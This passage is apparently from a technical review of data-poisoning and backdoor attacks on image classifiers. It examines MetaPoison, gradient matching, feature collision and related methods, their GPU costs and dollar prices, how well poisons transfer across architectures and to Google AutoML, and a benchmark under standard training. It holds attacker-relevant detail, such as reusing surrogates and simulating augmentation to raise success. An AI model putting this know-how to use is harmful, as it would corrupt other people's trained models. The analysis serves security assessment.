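Feature collision takes 12,000 passes per poison by the same count. Huang and Geiping conclude that MetaPoison and feature collision need about the same amount of computation, apart from the initial training of the surrogates. They also report that MetaPoison takes about 6 GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for six hours) to make 500 poisons on CIFAR-10.

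The count per poison is misleading here because feature collision processes only the poisons, while MetaPoison's simulated training steps also run on clean photographs. When poisons make up 1% of the training set, there are 99 clean photographs for each poison. MetaPoison makes 5,760 passes over 50,000 photographs, so it processes 288 million images, counting repeats. Feature collision would process 6 million for the same 500 poisons. MetaPoison therefore processes 48 times as many images, although the ratio of running times also depends on the networks.

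Geiping and colleagues count MetaPoison's work in training epochs, which include the clean photographs. For each adjustment of each surrogate they count two simulated steps and one ordinary epoch of training, and they double all three:

$$3\times2\times60\times24=8{,}640.$$

They then add the initial training, which brings the 24 surrogates to different stages and takes $0+1+\dots+23$ epochs. They print this sum as 253 and the total as 8,893, but the sum is 276, so the total should be 8,916. This error is tiny compared with the effect of doubling the ordinary epoch, which isn't needed because the attacker doesn't differentiate through that epoch. Without that doubling, the corrected total would be 7,476.

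Even a careful epoch count is only a rough guide to running time. Geiping and colleagues count the initial training as about 3% of the work, but Huang and Geiping report that loading previously trained surrogates saved about one hour in six. Both of Huang and Geiping's times are rounded, so the real discrepancy may be smaller.

### ImageNet in hours and dollars

Geiping and colleagues used their epoch count to estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days, or 12,000 GPU-hours, on ImageNet with an 18-layer network and over a million training pictures. Their own gradient matching attack took less than four GPU-hours, at least 3,000 times less. They did not run MetaPoison at that scale because they considered it infeasible, and they acknowledge that clever caching would reduce the estimate.

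The four hours look plausible. Geiping and colleagues adjust the poisons 250 times from each of 8 random starting points, which makes 2,000 passes over the poisons. With a poison budget of 0.1% of ImageNet, typical of their tests on that dataset, those passes process as many images as two epochs of ordinary training. Their MetaPoison estimate implies about 81 minutes per epoch, so two epochs would take 2.7 hours, and differentiating the gradients adds some time. The time grows with the budget, so poisoning 1% of ImageNet would take roughly ten times as long.

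The four hours do not include training a surrogate, because Geiping and colleagues downloaded a public one. They train their own networks for 40 epochs, and training a surrogate the same way would add about 54 hours at 81 minutes per epoch. An attacker without a suitable public model would therefore need about 58 GPU-hours, still about 200 times less than MetaPoison. So the better method accounts for a factor of about 200, and using a surrogate that someone else had already trained accounts for the remaining factor of 15.

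Converting these hours to money requires a rental price. According to Silicon Data figures cited in a Russian news report, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), the price of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 by August. Individual providers can charge more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the cloud company Nebius's price as $4.50 from 1 October. Laurent's *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026) lists machines with eight H100s at $55.04 an hour from Amazon and $88.49 from Google, or about $6.90 and $11.10 per processor. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median for the oldest group of processors at $1.06.

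At $3 an hour, gradient matching on ImageNet costs less than $12 with a public surrogate and about $175 without one. MetaPoison would cost more than $36,000. These amounts are probably too high, because Geiping and colleagues ran their timed experiments on the RTX 2080 Ti, a much slower card than the H100. At $1.06 an hour, the cheapest and most expensive of the three attacks would cost about $4 and $13,000, and at Google's price about $44 and $133,000. At any of these prices, almost anyone could pay for the cheapest attack. Most individuals couldn't pay for the most expensive one, but a company or a government could.

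### How much the first-order method saves

Zheng and Li measured seconds per adjustment and per surrogate on a single Titan graphics card. For 500 poisons on ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, MetaPoison took 95.4 seconds and their first-order method took 48.1. The total time depends on how many adjustments and surrogates the attacker uses. Zheng and Li use 8 surrogates by default but don't state the number of adjustments. The table gives the GPU-hours for 500 poisons if both methods use 60 adjustments, the number Huang and Geiping used.

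| Network | MetaPoison, 24 surrogates | MetaPoison, 8 surrogates | First-order, 24 surrogates | First-order, 8 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNetBN (6 layers) | 10.2 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| VGG-13 | 28.7 | 9.6 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-20 | 38.2 | 12.7 | 19.2 | 6.4 |

On ResNet-20, the first-order method with 8 surrogates takes a sixth as long as MetaPoison with its usual 24. Using fewer surrogates makes it three times faster, and a MetaPoison user could do the same. The first-order shortcut contributes less, a factor of two on ResNet-20 and 1.6 on the small network.

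Using fewer surrogates saves money only if the attack still works. Huang and Geiping found that success rose with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at around 24. Zheng and Li reported high success with 8, but they also blended the target into their poisons, so their result doesn't show that MetaPoison would do as well with 8. They say their attack achieves a "comparable attack success rate" in half the time, but they don't report MetaPoison's success rates alongside their own. If their method needed twice as many adjustments, the saving would disappear.

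Their timings for 50 poisons help explain why the shortcut saves no more than half. With a tenth of the poisons, each adjustment on ResNet-20 still took 48.6 seconds for MetaPoison and 30.1 for the first-order method. If the time grows linearly with the number of poisons, about 28 of the first-order method's 48.1 seconds would remain with no poisons. The attacker probably spends most of those 28 seconds training the surrogate on the whole dataset between adjustments, and computing the poisons' gradient faster can't reduce that. Gradient matching avoids this training by leaving the surrogate's weights fixed, which is a large part of why it takes so little compute.

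The table also lets us check how well running times carry over between laboratories. Huang and Geiping's attack on their default 6-layer network took about 6 GPU-hours, while Zheng and Li's timings imply about 10 for the same attack. Different GPUs or code could easily explain the gap, but it is still a reason to treat a published running time as uncertain by a factor of about two, which is roughly the saving that Zheng and Li claim.

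### Costs missing from the published figures

A full estimate covers everything the attacker has to run to obtain one working set of poisons, including surrogate training, any restarts, failed attempts and the tests that identify the failures. Authors rarely add all of this up, but a reader can often spot what is missing. A time "per step" or "per model" can't be converted to a total without the number of steps or models. "Pretrained model" usually means that the quoted time excludes training. With restarts, the total should equal the time for one run multiplied by the number of runs. Geiping and colleagues used eight restarts in all their experiments, so their four hours presumably include all eight.

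The running time and the success rate also have to come from the same settings. In one CIFAR-10 test, Geiping and colleagues reduced the number of adjustments from 250 to 50, which should cut the computation by about four fifths, but the attack success rate fell from 91% to 40%. Combining the short run's time with the long run's success rate would overstate the attack's efficiency.

It is tempting to account for failures by dividing the cost by the success rate. On an 18-layer network, Geiping and colleagues measured success rates of 90% for gradient matching and 42.5% for MetaPoison. The division would multiply MetaPoison's cost by 2.4 and gradient matching's by only 1.1. (They ran MetaPoison's original code, but with a larger perturbation bound than the one its settings were tuned for, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to it.)

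However, the division is valid only if failures are random and the attacker can try again. Huang and Geiping found that success varied greatly between target images of the same class, so an attacker with a difficult target may fail however many attempts they make. The attacker also can't make the company collect new data and retrain whenever an attempt fails.

The alternative is to test the poisons on a practice victim first. Huang and Geiping's results suggest that no check requiring less compute would be enough. In one experiment, the loss that the attacker minimises stopped improving after about 25 adjustments, but success on newly trained victims kept rising up to 200, so an attacker watching only the loss could not tell how good the poisons were. On ImageNet, training one practice victim for 40 epochs would take about 54 GPU-hours at the rate given above, more than ten times as long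 as making the poisons. An attacker who skips this test won't know whether the attack will work.

An attacker who trains an ImageNet surrogate can reuse it for other targets. Poisons for ten separate targets would therefore take about 94 GPU-hours, with 54 to train the surrogate and four for each target. That is roughly $28 per target, compared with $175 for a single target. Reusing surrogates saves less time for MetaPoison on CIFAR-10, where it reduces the total from 6 hours to 5.

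Attackers can also pursue several targets with one set of poisons. With a fixed poison budget of 1%, Geiping and colleagues found success rates of 90% for one target, 65% for each of two, and 36% for each of four. With four targets, about 1.45 succeed on average, against 0.9 with one, so if the running time stays about the same, the computation per success falls by more than a third. This helps an attacker who would be satisfied with any of the four, but one who needs a particular image misclassified does much better with a set of poisons made for that image alone.

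### Whether high cost gives defenders time

Making poisons with MetaPoison took far more computation than altering an input to fool a trained model. Huang and Geiping, who created the attack, argued that this gave researchers time to develop defences before poisoning became a dominant threat.

*MetaPoison* came out in April 2020. In September, largely the same group, which had pointed out the computing problem, released *Witches' Brew*, with an attack that reduced the estimated 500 GPU-days on ImageNet to four hours.

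The argument is weak because the running time of the best published method is only an upper limit on the computation an attacker needs. To rely on the amount of computation as a protection, a defender would need some reason to believe that no method needs less. Huang and Geiping suggest studying learning techniques that rest on computational hardness, which might eventually provide such a reason, but nothing about MetaPoison provided one. The claim was also weak for small datasets from the start, since 6 GPU-hours costs about $18 at today's price.

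The argument still holds in a weaker form, because a high cost can delay attacks. Huang and Geiping wrote only about the cost "at the moment", and for those five months the cost of poisoning ImageNet with published tools would have deterred most individuals. Nobody can tell in advance how long such a delay will last, so an assessor who rates an attack as too expensive should date the judgement and look for cheaper successors before relying on it again.

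Rising GPU rental prices won't restore the cost barrier. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (2026) cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as reporting that rental prices have risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200. These increases make an attack more expensive for the same number of GPU-hours, but even the larger one is tiny compared with a 3,000-fold reduction in the hours.

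### Comparing with a cheap attack

An attack that needs a lot of computation is worth running only if a faster one would do less damage. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues (2021) tested whether the extra computation was justified for indiscriminate attacks on linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Existing attacks solved the bilevel problem, retraining the classifier many times. Cinà and colleagues instead used a rule of thumb, placing poisons where the examples of one class are most densely packed and giving them the label of the other class. The attacker needs a sample of similar data but no model.

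On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the attack by Cinà and colleagues made 75 poisons in 6 to 9 seconds on an ordinary processor. A bilevel attack on logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, took almost five hours on the horse and ship pair, about 2,600 times as long. The gap was much smaller for support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, where the bilevel attack sometimes finished in 40 seconds. The faster attack reduced accuracy about as much as the bilevel attack, and in some settings more. Cinà and colleagues also included an even cruder baseline, which flips the labels of randomly chosen examples.

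These results don't apply directly to attacks on deep networks. The training sets had only 300 or 400 clean images, poisons made up a fifth of the data in the timed runs, and the attacker could give them false labels. Cinà and colleagues left nonlinear models for later work. In targeted clean-label attacks on deep networks trained from scratch, an objective that needs less compute can fail, as feature collision did on an 18-layer network.

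The computation needed to craft a targeted attack depends heavily on whether the attacker can choose labels. An attacker who can would add the bird photograph to the training data with the label "dog", which takes no computation. If a system accepts labels from outsiders, an assessor should assume that crafting a targeted attack takes almost no computation, whatever the clean-label papers report.

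Zheng and Li don't report how well their attack works if they only blend the bird into the dog photographs and skip the computation that follows. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of their 97.8% success rate comes from the computation. In one experiment they left out the blend and poisoned photographs of aeroplanes so that the victim would fail to recognise another aeroplane. They still succeeded 96.7% of the time, so the computation clearly has some effect. But in that experiment they doubled the perturbation bound to 16/255 and counted any wrong class as a success, which makes the task easier than getting the victim to classify a bird as a dog.

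## Testing how general an attack is

The aeroplane experiment is part of Zheng and Li's case for calling their attack "general-purpose". The term combines several claims that need separate evidence. An attack might work in more than one training regime, for more than one attacker goal, on architectures other than the surrogate's, under training settings the attacker didn't plan for, or on data other than photographs.

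A claim that an attack is general can mean either that the attacker can rerun the method for each new case or that a single set of poisons works in many cases. An attacker who has to rerun the method must find out how the victim trains before making the poisons, while one whose poisons work widely can leave them on the web for anyone to collect.

The table shows what four papers tested. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) presents an attack designed only to lower overall accuracy, a goal on which the general-purpose attacks perform badly. "Self-concealment" is the goal of the aeroplane experiment. A dash means that the paper's main experiments include no such test.

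| Claim | Same poisons reused? | Huang and Geiping | Geiping and colleagues | Zheng and Li | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training regime | No | new last layer, fine-tuning, from scratch | from scratch | from scratch | from scratch |
| Attacker goal | No | one or several targets, self-concealment, indiscriminate | one or several targets | one target, self-concealment | indiscriminate |
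| Architecture | Yes | 3 networks | 3 networks | 3 networks | 3 models, on digits |
| Training settings | Yes | learning rate, batch size, regularisation, random crops and flips | random crops and flips | – | random changes to images, as a defence |
| Commercial system | Yes | Google AutoML | Google AutoML | – | – |
| Kind of data | No | photographs | photographs | photographs, network traffic | photographs, handwritten digits |

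### Training regimes

Of these attacks, MetaPoison has been shown to work in the widest range of settings. When the victim trained only a new last layer on a frozen network, Huang and Geiping needed just one poisoned photograph of a dog, in a set of about 2,000 photographs of dogs and fish, to succeed with each of their ten target fish. When the victim fine-tuned a whole network on CIFAR-10, about 25 poisons among 50,000 photographs (0.05%) gave a 100% success rate. When the victim trained from scratch, 500 poisons (1%) gave success rates between 40% and 90%, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Each of those rates comes from ten target images, with six victim models per target.

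Attacking a model trained from scratch took twenty times as many poisons as attacking a fine-tuned one, and still succeeded less often. Part of the gap arises because the attacker had the victim's exact starting weights only in the fine-tuning test.

Huang and Geiping found that feature collision succeeded 0% of the time against victims trained from scratch, at every budget they tried. This result is specific to their settings, since Geiping and colleagues had partial success with the same objective on a 6-layer network when they allowed changes of up to 32/255, four times Huang and Geiping's bound.

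Huang and Geiping looked at the features in a few successful attacks to see how MetaPoison works without a feature collision. In fine-tuning, the poisons' features stayed well away from the target's, but retraining still moved the target across the class boundary. In training from scratch, the target drifted steadily towards the poisons' class while the network was learning to separate the other pictures. These results fit MetaPoison's objective, which depends only on the result of some training steps. An attacker can therefore use it whichever layers the victim trains.

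However, Huang and Geiping made new poisons for each regime. They didn't test whether poisons made for training from scratch also work on a victim that fine-tunes, so an attacker who doesn't know the regime can't count on any of these rates. Zheng and Li's evidence is narrower still, because they retrained the victim from scratch in every attempt they report. Their attack would probably work in fine-tuning too, since that was the easier case for MetaPoison, but they use "general-purpose" in their title without testing that case.

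Huang and Geiping consider training from scratch the more important case because fine-tuning datasets tend to be small and carefully chosen, while the large datasets used for training from scratch often come straight from the web. This is a sensible rule of thumb, although poisoning the same percentage of a larger dataset requires more poisons.

Huang and Geiping's running time and success rates also come from making different numbers of poisons. The 6 GPU-hours quoted earlier are for making 500 poisons, but for their main experiments they made 5,000 together and took subsets of different sizes. In a separate test, 500 poisons drawn from the larger set worked better than 500 made on their own. If Zheng and Li's timings for 50 and 500 poisons extrapolate linearly, making 5,000 takes about six times as long as making 500. The extra computation is useful to the attacker because the attack still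 works if only some of the poisons reach the victim's dataset.

### Attacker goals

For self-concealment, Huang and Geiping replaced the attacker's loss with one that falls as the victim becomes less confident in the target's true class. The attack succeeded against all 20 victims when the target was a bird, and against 19 of 20 when it was an aeroplane.

The poison budget in those tests was 10%. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a 10% budget drawn from one class includes every training picture in that class. To get one bird picture misclassified, the attacker altered every bird picture in the training set. Huang and Geiping's example of face recognition makes this level of control more plausible, because people who submit altered photographs of themselves may well control every picture in their class. But those pictures would be a tiny share of the training data for a system that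 recognises thousands of people, and the experiment doesn't cover that case.

Zheng and Li's 96.7% may be less impressive than its apparent budget of 1% suggests (1% is their default, and they mention no other budget for this test). They tested under the easier conditions noted earlier and don't report how often a clean model misclassifies the same aeroplanes. This baseline matters when any wrong class counts as a success. Huang and Geiping's ResNet-20 victims, for example, classified only about 80% of ordinary test pictures correctly, even without poisons. Huang and Geiping checked their targets on clean models, which classified most of them correctly.

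An attacker may also be unable to find enough pictures in one class. Huang and Geiping note that in a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, poisoning a single class can alter at most 0.1% of the data. They therefore tried spreading the poisons evenly over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, using 1% of the dataset from each, to make victim models classify a bird as a class chosen by the attacker. This worked 40–50% of the time on average. For most of the nine possible wrong classes, the victim models predicted the attacker's chosen class more often than any other.

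The ImageNet budgets also look much larger when measured against a single class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, and Geiping and colleagues take all their poisons from the class that the attacker wants the target assigned to. Their usual budget of 0.1% therefore means altering nearly every training picture of, say, Labradors. At 0.05%, or about half the class, they still poisoned an 18-layer network 80% of the time with a bound of 8/255. Few attackers could alter half the Labrador pictures in somebody else's collection.

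Attacks that target more inputs are harder. Huang and Geiping tried attacking five targets at once, and also more than ten altered versions of one target, which is closer to recognising a real object from different angles. Both attacks had double-digit success rates. Poisons meant to make victim models misclassify birds in general, or everything, added only a few percentage points of error. Huang and Geiping suggest that a loss covering many images puts too many constraints on the poisons.

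An attacker who can choose labels has more options. Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, aimed either to make a model assign all inputs to one class or to ruin its accuracy on one class while preserving it on the others. For the first aim, they strengthen the features of an image's true class, weaken those of the chosen class, and then give the image the chosen label. They report success with networks as large as ResNet-50 and on ImageNet. Because these poisons carry false labels, the results don't support any claim about clean-label attacks. Zhao and Lao also describe the training of their victim models as "end-to-end", which could mislead readers. They retrain every layer but start from pre-trained weights, which is fine-tuning, whereas Huang and Geiping use the same phrase for training from scratch.

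### Lowering accuracy in general

Lu and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker could do by adding poisoned data equal to 3% of a full dataset. Their attack returns to the bilevel problem and tries to maximize the victim's error on held-out pictures. They keep the inverse Hessian that the faster attacks drop, and approximate its product with a vector as Koh and Liang did. They also train a separate network to turn ordinary pictures into poisons, so the running time doesn't grow with the number of poisons.

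On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered an 18-layer network's accuracy by 5.54 percentage points, from 94.95% to 89.41%. MetaPoison, adapted to the same goal, lowered it by 2.05 points, and giving the added pictures false labels lowered it by 0.16. Lu and colleagues used eight graphics processors for 162 hours. If all eight ran throughout, that is about 1,300 GPU-hours, or nearly $1,400 even at the $1.06 an hour quoted earlier for old hardware. That is a lot of computation for a model that still works fairly well, and they say they would like 3% of poisons to reduce accuracy far more.

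Older attacks were less effective on full-sized datasets. Muñoz-González and colleagues' attack ran for 2,153 hours against a small convolutional network on the handwritten digits and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points. Lu and colleagues found that two earlier attacks on simpler models weakened as the training set grew, even with the share of poisons fixed at 3%. An attack that works well with 1,000 training examples may therefore have little effect with 60,000.

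More computation might not have helped. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compared poisoning with editing a model's weights directly. On the digit dataset, poisoning changed a convolutional network's weights by 74% of their original size and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. A direct edit of at most 50% lowered it by 24.78 points. So poisoning could change the weights a lot, but not in the ways that would do much damage.

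Lu and colleagues then ask which weights an attacker can reach at all. Suppose the attacker wants the victim to end up with weights $w$. Training can settle there only if the pull of the clean data and the pull of the poisons cancel out:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(w)+\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta L_p(w)=0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisons per clean example and both losses are averages. For logistic regression with two classes, take the inner product of both sides with $w$. Each example then contributes $-t/(1+e^t)$, where $t$ is its score under $w$, positive if the model agrees with the label and negative if it doesn't. Clean examples that the model gets badly wrong contribute large positive numbers, with no upper limit. The poisons have to supply negative numbers to balance them, but $-t/(1+e^t)$ never falls below about −0.28. The attacker therefore needs

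$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\langle w,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(w)\rangle}{0.28}.$$

If a model gives every clean example a score of −5, each one contributes 4.97, so the attacker would need about 18 poisons per clean example. No algorithm can reduce that number.

This threshold applies to one particular set of weights and doesn't cap the loss of accuracy. Dividing all the weights by 100 leaves every decision of the model unchanged, but the clean examples now score only −0.05 and the threshold falls to about 9%. But the poisons must then score about 26 times as far from the boundary as the clean examples do, which may be impossible under a tight perturbation bound. For a deep network, no such simple formula covers all the weights that would do the damage. Engstrom and colleagues' later attack did far more damage, which also shows that Lu and colleagues' 2022 figures were not a limit, although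 the later attack could change labels and set pixels freely.

For indiscriminate attacks, the poison budget may limit an attacker more than computation does. A method's success against single targets is also a poor guide to how well it lowers overall accuracy.

### Unknown architectures and settings

Several authors tested whether the same poisons work on more than one architecture. Zheng and Li reached a 97.8% success rate by making new poisons for each architecture. When they reused poisons on architectures other than the surrogate's, the rate dropped to about 80%.

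Their figures for this test are inconsistent. The text gives success rates of 80.0%, 75.0% and 88.3% for poisons made on ConvNetBN, VGG-13 and ResNet-20, each from 60 attempts. Their table of transfer results doesn't label whether the rows or the columns are the surrogates. Excluding the cases where surrogate and victim match, its rows average 85.0%, 80.0% and 75.0%, and its columns 75.0%, 76.7% and 88.3%, so neither set matches the text. Swapped labels can't explain this, because the rates in the text add up to 146 successes in 180 attempts and those in the table to 144.

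The overall rate is about 80% either way, so the main claim still holds. The inconsistency matters more for choosing a surrogate, because ResNet-20 is the best choice according to the text but the worst if the table's rows are the surrogates.

In Huang and Geiping's tests, poisons made on ResNet-20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two networks, while poisons made on VGG-13 worked much less well on ResNet-20. They suggest that this is because VGG-13 has no *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale a network's internal values during training. They advise attackers to use the strongest surrogate available, but an attacker has to run similar tests to find out which one that is.

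Gradient matching doesn't show the same pattern. Geiping and colleagues made poisons on an 18-layer ResNet and tested them in 100 fixed cases with a bound of 8/255. The success rate was 45% on new networks of the same kind, 36% on MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, and 8% on VGG11. Poisons transferred easily from a ResNet to a VGG network in the other paper, but the two papers differ in the attack, the number of surrogates, and the training settings, so it's hard to say which difference is responsible.

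Geiping and colleagues describe this weakness as easy to avoid. Success on VGG11 rose to 35% when they used six surrogates, two of each architecture, but VGG11 was one of those architectures and so was no longer unknown to the attacker. This approach helps an attacker who can list the likely architectures, but the result doesn't show whether the attack works on a network that isn't on the list. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues still listed poisons that work across architectures as a topic for future research.

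Zheng and Li's evidence is weaker in its test images, which covered one pair of classes and three birds per architecture, than in its choice of architectures. Huang and Geiping tested every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets per pair, and found that the attack could succeed on every pair. The bird and dog pair was about average. Trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest. To save time, they used a tenth of the dataset and a 10% budget, so only the comparison between pairs is informative. Success depended more on the individual target image than on the pair of classes.

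Using a single pair is therefore less worrying than using only three birds. If one bird in four resisted the attack completely, three birds picked at random would all be vulnerable 42% of the time, so Zheng and Li's results are compatible with an attack that fails on a sizeable minority of targets.

Changes in training settings caused MetaPoison fewer problems. Huang and Geiping made poisons with a single set of training choices, then varied the victim's learning rate, batch size and *regularisation*, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. They also had victims crop and mirror the pictures at random. They trained 30 victims for each of ten birds, and none of the changes reduced success substantially. Gradient matching was more sensitive to random cropping and mirroring, which cut its success rate from 100% to 32.5%. Geiping and colleagues raised the rate to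 91% by simulating the same operations while making the poisons. Attackers can anticipate these operations because they are standard practice, but they can't anticipate every choice a victim might make.

### Google's AutoML

Google Cloud AutoML trained models on customers' datasets without revealing the architecture or settings, so researchers could test an attack without knowing either. Huang and Geiping uploaded CIFAR-10 with the poisons they had already made on ResNet-20. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten birds, and report a success rate above 15% at a budget of 0.5%. With 20 models, the standard error at that rate is about 8 percentage points.

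Geiping and colleagues did the same with ImageNet, using one target, five training runs, a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 32/255. The attacker's label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, and was its first answer in one. *Witches' Brew* counts only the first answer as a success in its other experiments, so the comparable rate is 20%. One success in five runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%, and using only one target adds further uncertainty.

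Huang and Geiping conclude that poisoning is "a credible threat to real-world systems". The tests show that poisons made on an academic network can affect a commercial one. But most attempts failed, so the tests are much weaker evidence that anyone could rely on the attack. The tests date from 2020, and a provider can change its training methods at any time.

The researchers also had an advantage that an attacker who leaves poisons on the web would lack. AutoML hid the training procedure from them, but they uploaded the data themselves, so they knew every clean picture and knew that all the poisons were in the dataset.

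### From photographs to network traffic

Among these authors, only Zheng and Li used data other than pictures, and they converted it into pictures first. They used USTC-TFC2016, a collection of recorded network traffic, to attack a model that recognises which application a piece of traffic came from. The standard preparation for this dataset splits the traffic into units, randomises the network addresses, and trims or pads each unit to 784 bytes. Each byte becomes one grey pixel in a 28 by 28 square. A small convolutional network then classifies the squares as it would classify photographs.

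The goal was again to make the victim model misclassify targets from the class that Zheng and Li had altered. They sampled 20,000 training units from ten classes, chose ten target units per class and retrained ten models for each class. On average, the poisons changed the victim model's prediction on 9.7 of the ten targets. Only FaceTime (8.8 or 8.3) and Skype had lower scores, and Zheng and Li guess that video calls have peculiar features that make them easier to recognise.

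Even as an experiment on images, the study leaves out necessary figures. Zheng and Li say that the poisoned models kept over 80% accuracy on other traffic, and sometimes over 90%, but they don't give a clean model's accuracy. If a clean model reached 99%, a fall to 80% would alert any competent operator. They also don't state the poison budget for this test, which was 10% if they altered all the training data in a class.

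The perturbation bound is the larger problem. Zheng and Li let each value change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they justify as common for grey images. That is about 76 steps on the usual 255-step scale, almost the same as the 77 steps they objected to when others blended a target into photographs at 30%. The bound is also meant to hide changes from the eye, so it has no clear meaning for network traffic, which people don't inspect as grey images.

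Altered network traffic must still form packets that computers can send and receive. Many bytes in a packet have a fixed function, such as giving its length, identifying the protocol, or holding a checksum that the receiver uses to detect damage. Changing a length field by 76 makes the packet's stated length incorrect. Changing any byte that a checksum covers means recomputing the checksum, which changes more bytes in a way that the attacker's gradient doesn't take into account. In encrypted traffic, altering a single byte of the protected content usually makes the receiver reject the data.

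Zheng and Li don't discuss any of this. They appear to have altered the finished squares, after randomising the addresses and cutting the units to length. A real attacker would have to alter the data before these steps, and the victim's randomisation would then overwrite any changes to the address bytes.

An attacker might still get malformed packets into a recording, since a machine that captures traffic can store packets that no application would accept. But a clean-label poison for the Skype class must also be something the victim would correctly label as Skype traffic, and a stream of packets that Skype would reject probably isn't. A convincing test would send the altered packets across a real network, capture and prepare them as the victim would, and then train the model on them.

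## Repeating the test under ordinary training and defences

Most of the success rates above come from people who invented the attack they were testing. They also chose how the victim trained, which pictures to use and how many attempts to make. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested what happens when somebody else makes those choices. They reproduced the conditions in which each of four attacks had originally worked, then changed one condition at a time.

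Two of the four were feature collision and the convex polytope attack. The other two were backdoor attacks whose trigger is a small patch in the corner of a picture. In the *clean-label backdoor*, the attacker distorts pictures until a model tends to misclassify them and then adds the patch, so that a model trained on them learns to rely on the patch. In the *hidden-trigger backdoor*, the attacker alters the training pictures, without adding a visible patch, until their features match those of pictures that contain it.

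Each trial used a randomly chosen target, class and set of pictures to alter. The table gives success rates in percent, each from 100 trials.

| Condition changed | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original conditions) | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard training procedure | 51 | 12 or 19 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
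| Perturbation bound of 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pre-training on different pictures | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Target mirrored | 7 | 40 | – | – |

Two entries repeat the original rate because their setups did not change. The convex polytope attack already used a ResNet-18 victim, and the clean-label backdoor already used different architectures for the surrogate and the victim.

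### What ordinary training does to the attacks

The "standard training procedure" combines up to three changes. The victim rescales the pixel values (normalisation), crops and mirrors the pictures at random (*data augmentation*), and uses stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, as its *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Feature collision and the convex polytope attack had originally been tested only on victims pre-trained with another optimiser, Adam. The convex polytope attack lost most of its effect, although Schwarzschild and colleagues give its success rate as 19% in their text and 12% in their appendix.

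They conclude that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison, but their figures support this for only one of the two attacks. With normalisation, augmentation and Adam, the convex polytope attack succeeded 37% of the time, and changing to SGD lowered its rate further. Feature collision succeeded more often with SGD (51%) than with Adam (42%), so its decline came entirely from normalisation and augmentation. The hidden-trigger backdoor provides the cleanest comparison because its original conditions already included normalisation and SGD. Adding augmentation alone cut its success from 69% to 11%.

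Victims have their own reason to train with augmentation, since it raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 87% to 95%. The older network used for feature collision reached only 74% in its original conditions, and few companies would deploy a model that inaccurate. An assessor can therefore ignore a success rate measured without augmentation unless the victim has a particular reason not to augment.

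Feature collision, the convex polytope attack and the hidden-trigger backdoor all succeeded less than 20% of the time when the attacker didn't know the victim's architecture. That lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain feature collision's low rate, because the attack apparently did no better when the attacker made the poisons on a ResNet-18, the same architecture as the victim. Knowing the architecture did help the hidden-trigger backdoor, which succeeded 18% of the time against a known ResNet-18 and 2% against an unknown one.

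The convex polytope attack did better in these tests than its other results suggest. It still succeeded 80% of the time when the bound fell from 25.5/255 to 8/255, so the heavy noise on its poisoned aeroplanes was mostly unnecessary. Its success rate rose to 100% when the victim's network had learned its features from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In the original tests, the victim had pre-trained on the same pictures that it later used for fine-tuning. A company that downloads a public network will usually fine-tune it on pictures the network has never seen, so the 100% is more relevant than the original 88%. Pre-training on CIFAR-100 made the other three attacks much less successful.

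Choosing the classes at random made a modest difference, although Schwarzschild and colleagues also describe this effect as dramatic, and random classes were easier to attack. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on the aeroplane and frog pair from its original tests and 92% of the time on random pairs. The corresponding rates for the convex polytope attack were 83% and 88%, a gap that chance could easily produce. The original choice of classes was too narrow, but it doesn't seem to have inflated either attack's success rate.

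For backdoors, the choice of patch matters far more, so a success rate applies only to the particular trigger tested. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rose from 20% with a patch 3 pixels wide to 69% with one 8 pixels wide, a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the clean-label backdoor the hidden-trigger patch, shrunk to the usual size, its success fell from 86% to 2%.

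### Six attacks under the same rules

Changing one condition at a time shows how fragile each attack is, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison because the attacks still start from different conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore also built a benchmark that tests every attack with the same bound of 8/255, standard training and one fixed list of randomly chosen targets. They added two newer attacks to the comparison, gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the convex polytope attack often leaves the target far from the centre of the surrounding poisons. Bullseye Polytope instead places the target at the average of the poisons' features, which makes the attack succeed more reliably.

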